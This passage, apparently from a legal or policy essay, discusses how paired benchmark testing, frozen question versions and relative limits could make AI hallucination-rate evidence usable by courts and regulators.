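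Testing two models on the same questions also makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose model A gives wrong answers to 300 of 3,000 questions and model B to 270, a difference of one percentage point. If experts had tested them on two different sets of questions, the margin of error would be ±1.5 points and the difference could easily be due to chance. If both models had answered the same questions, and both were wrong on 240, only A on 60 and only B on 30, the margin would be ±0.6 points and chance would be an unlikely explanation. An expert needs the results for each question to do this calculation, which is another reason to ask for more than the published score.

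A frozen benchmark becomes less useful as models learn its questions and the questions become too easy. This matters less in a lawsuit than for a regulator, because a court judges conduct at a particular time. A case about a model that a business chose in September 2026 should use version 1 of AA-Omniscience, and one about a choice made in November should use version 1.1. A regulator that wanted a lasting standard would have to replace the questions regularly and run the old and new versions on the same models, to show how much of any change in scores came from the questions.

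It could also set the limit relative to other models, for instance by requiring a hallucination rate no higher than the median for models on sale that day. Such a limit would survive a revision better than a fixed 10%. But it would make industry custom the measure of care, which Hand refused to do in *The T.J. Hooper*.

Testing the same model with and without the disputed safeguard avoids that difficulty. The expert runs both versions on the same frozen questions with the same grader, so most flaws in the benchmark affect both results. The court can then use the difference between the two scores, even if the next version of the benchmark would score the model differently.
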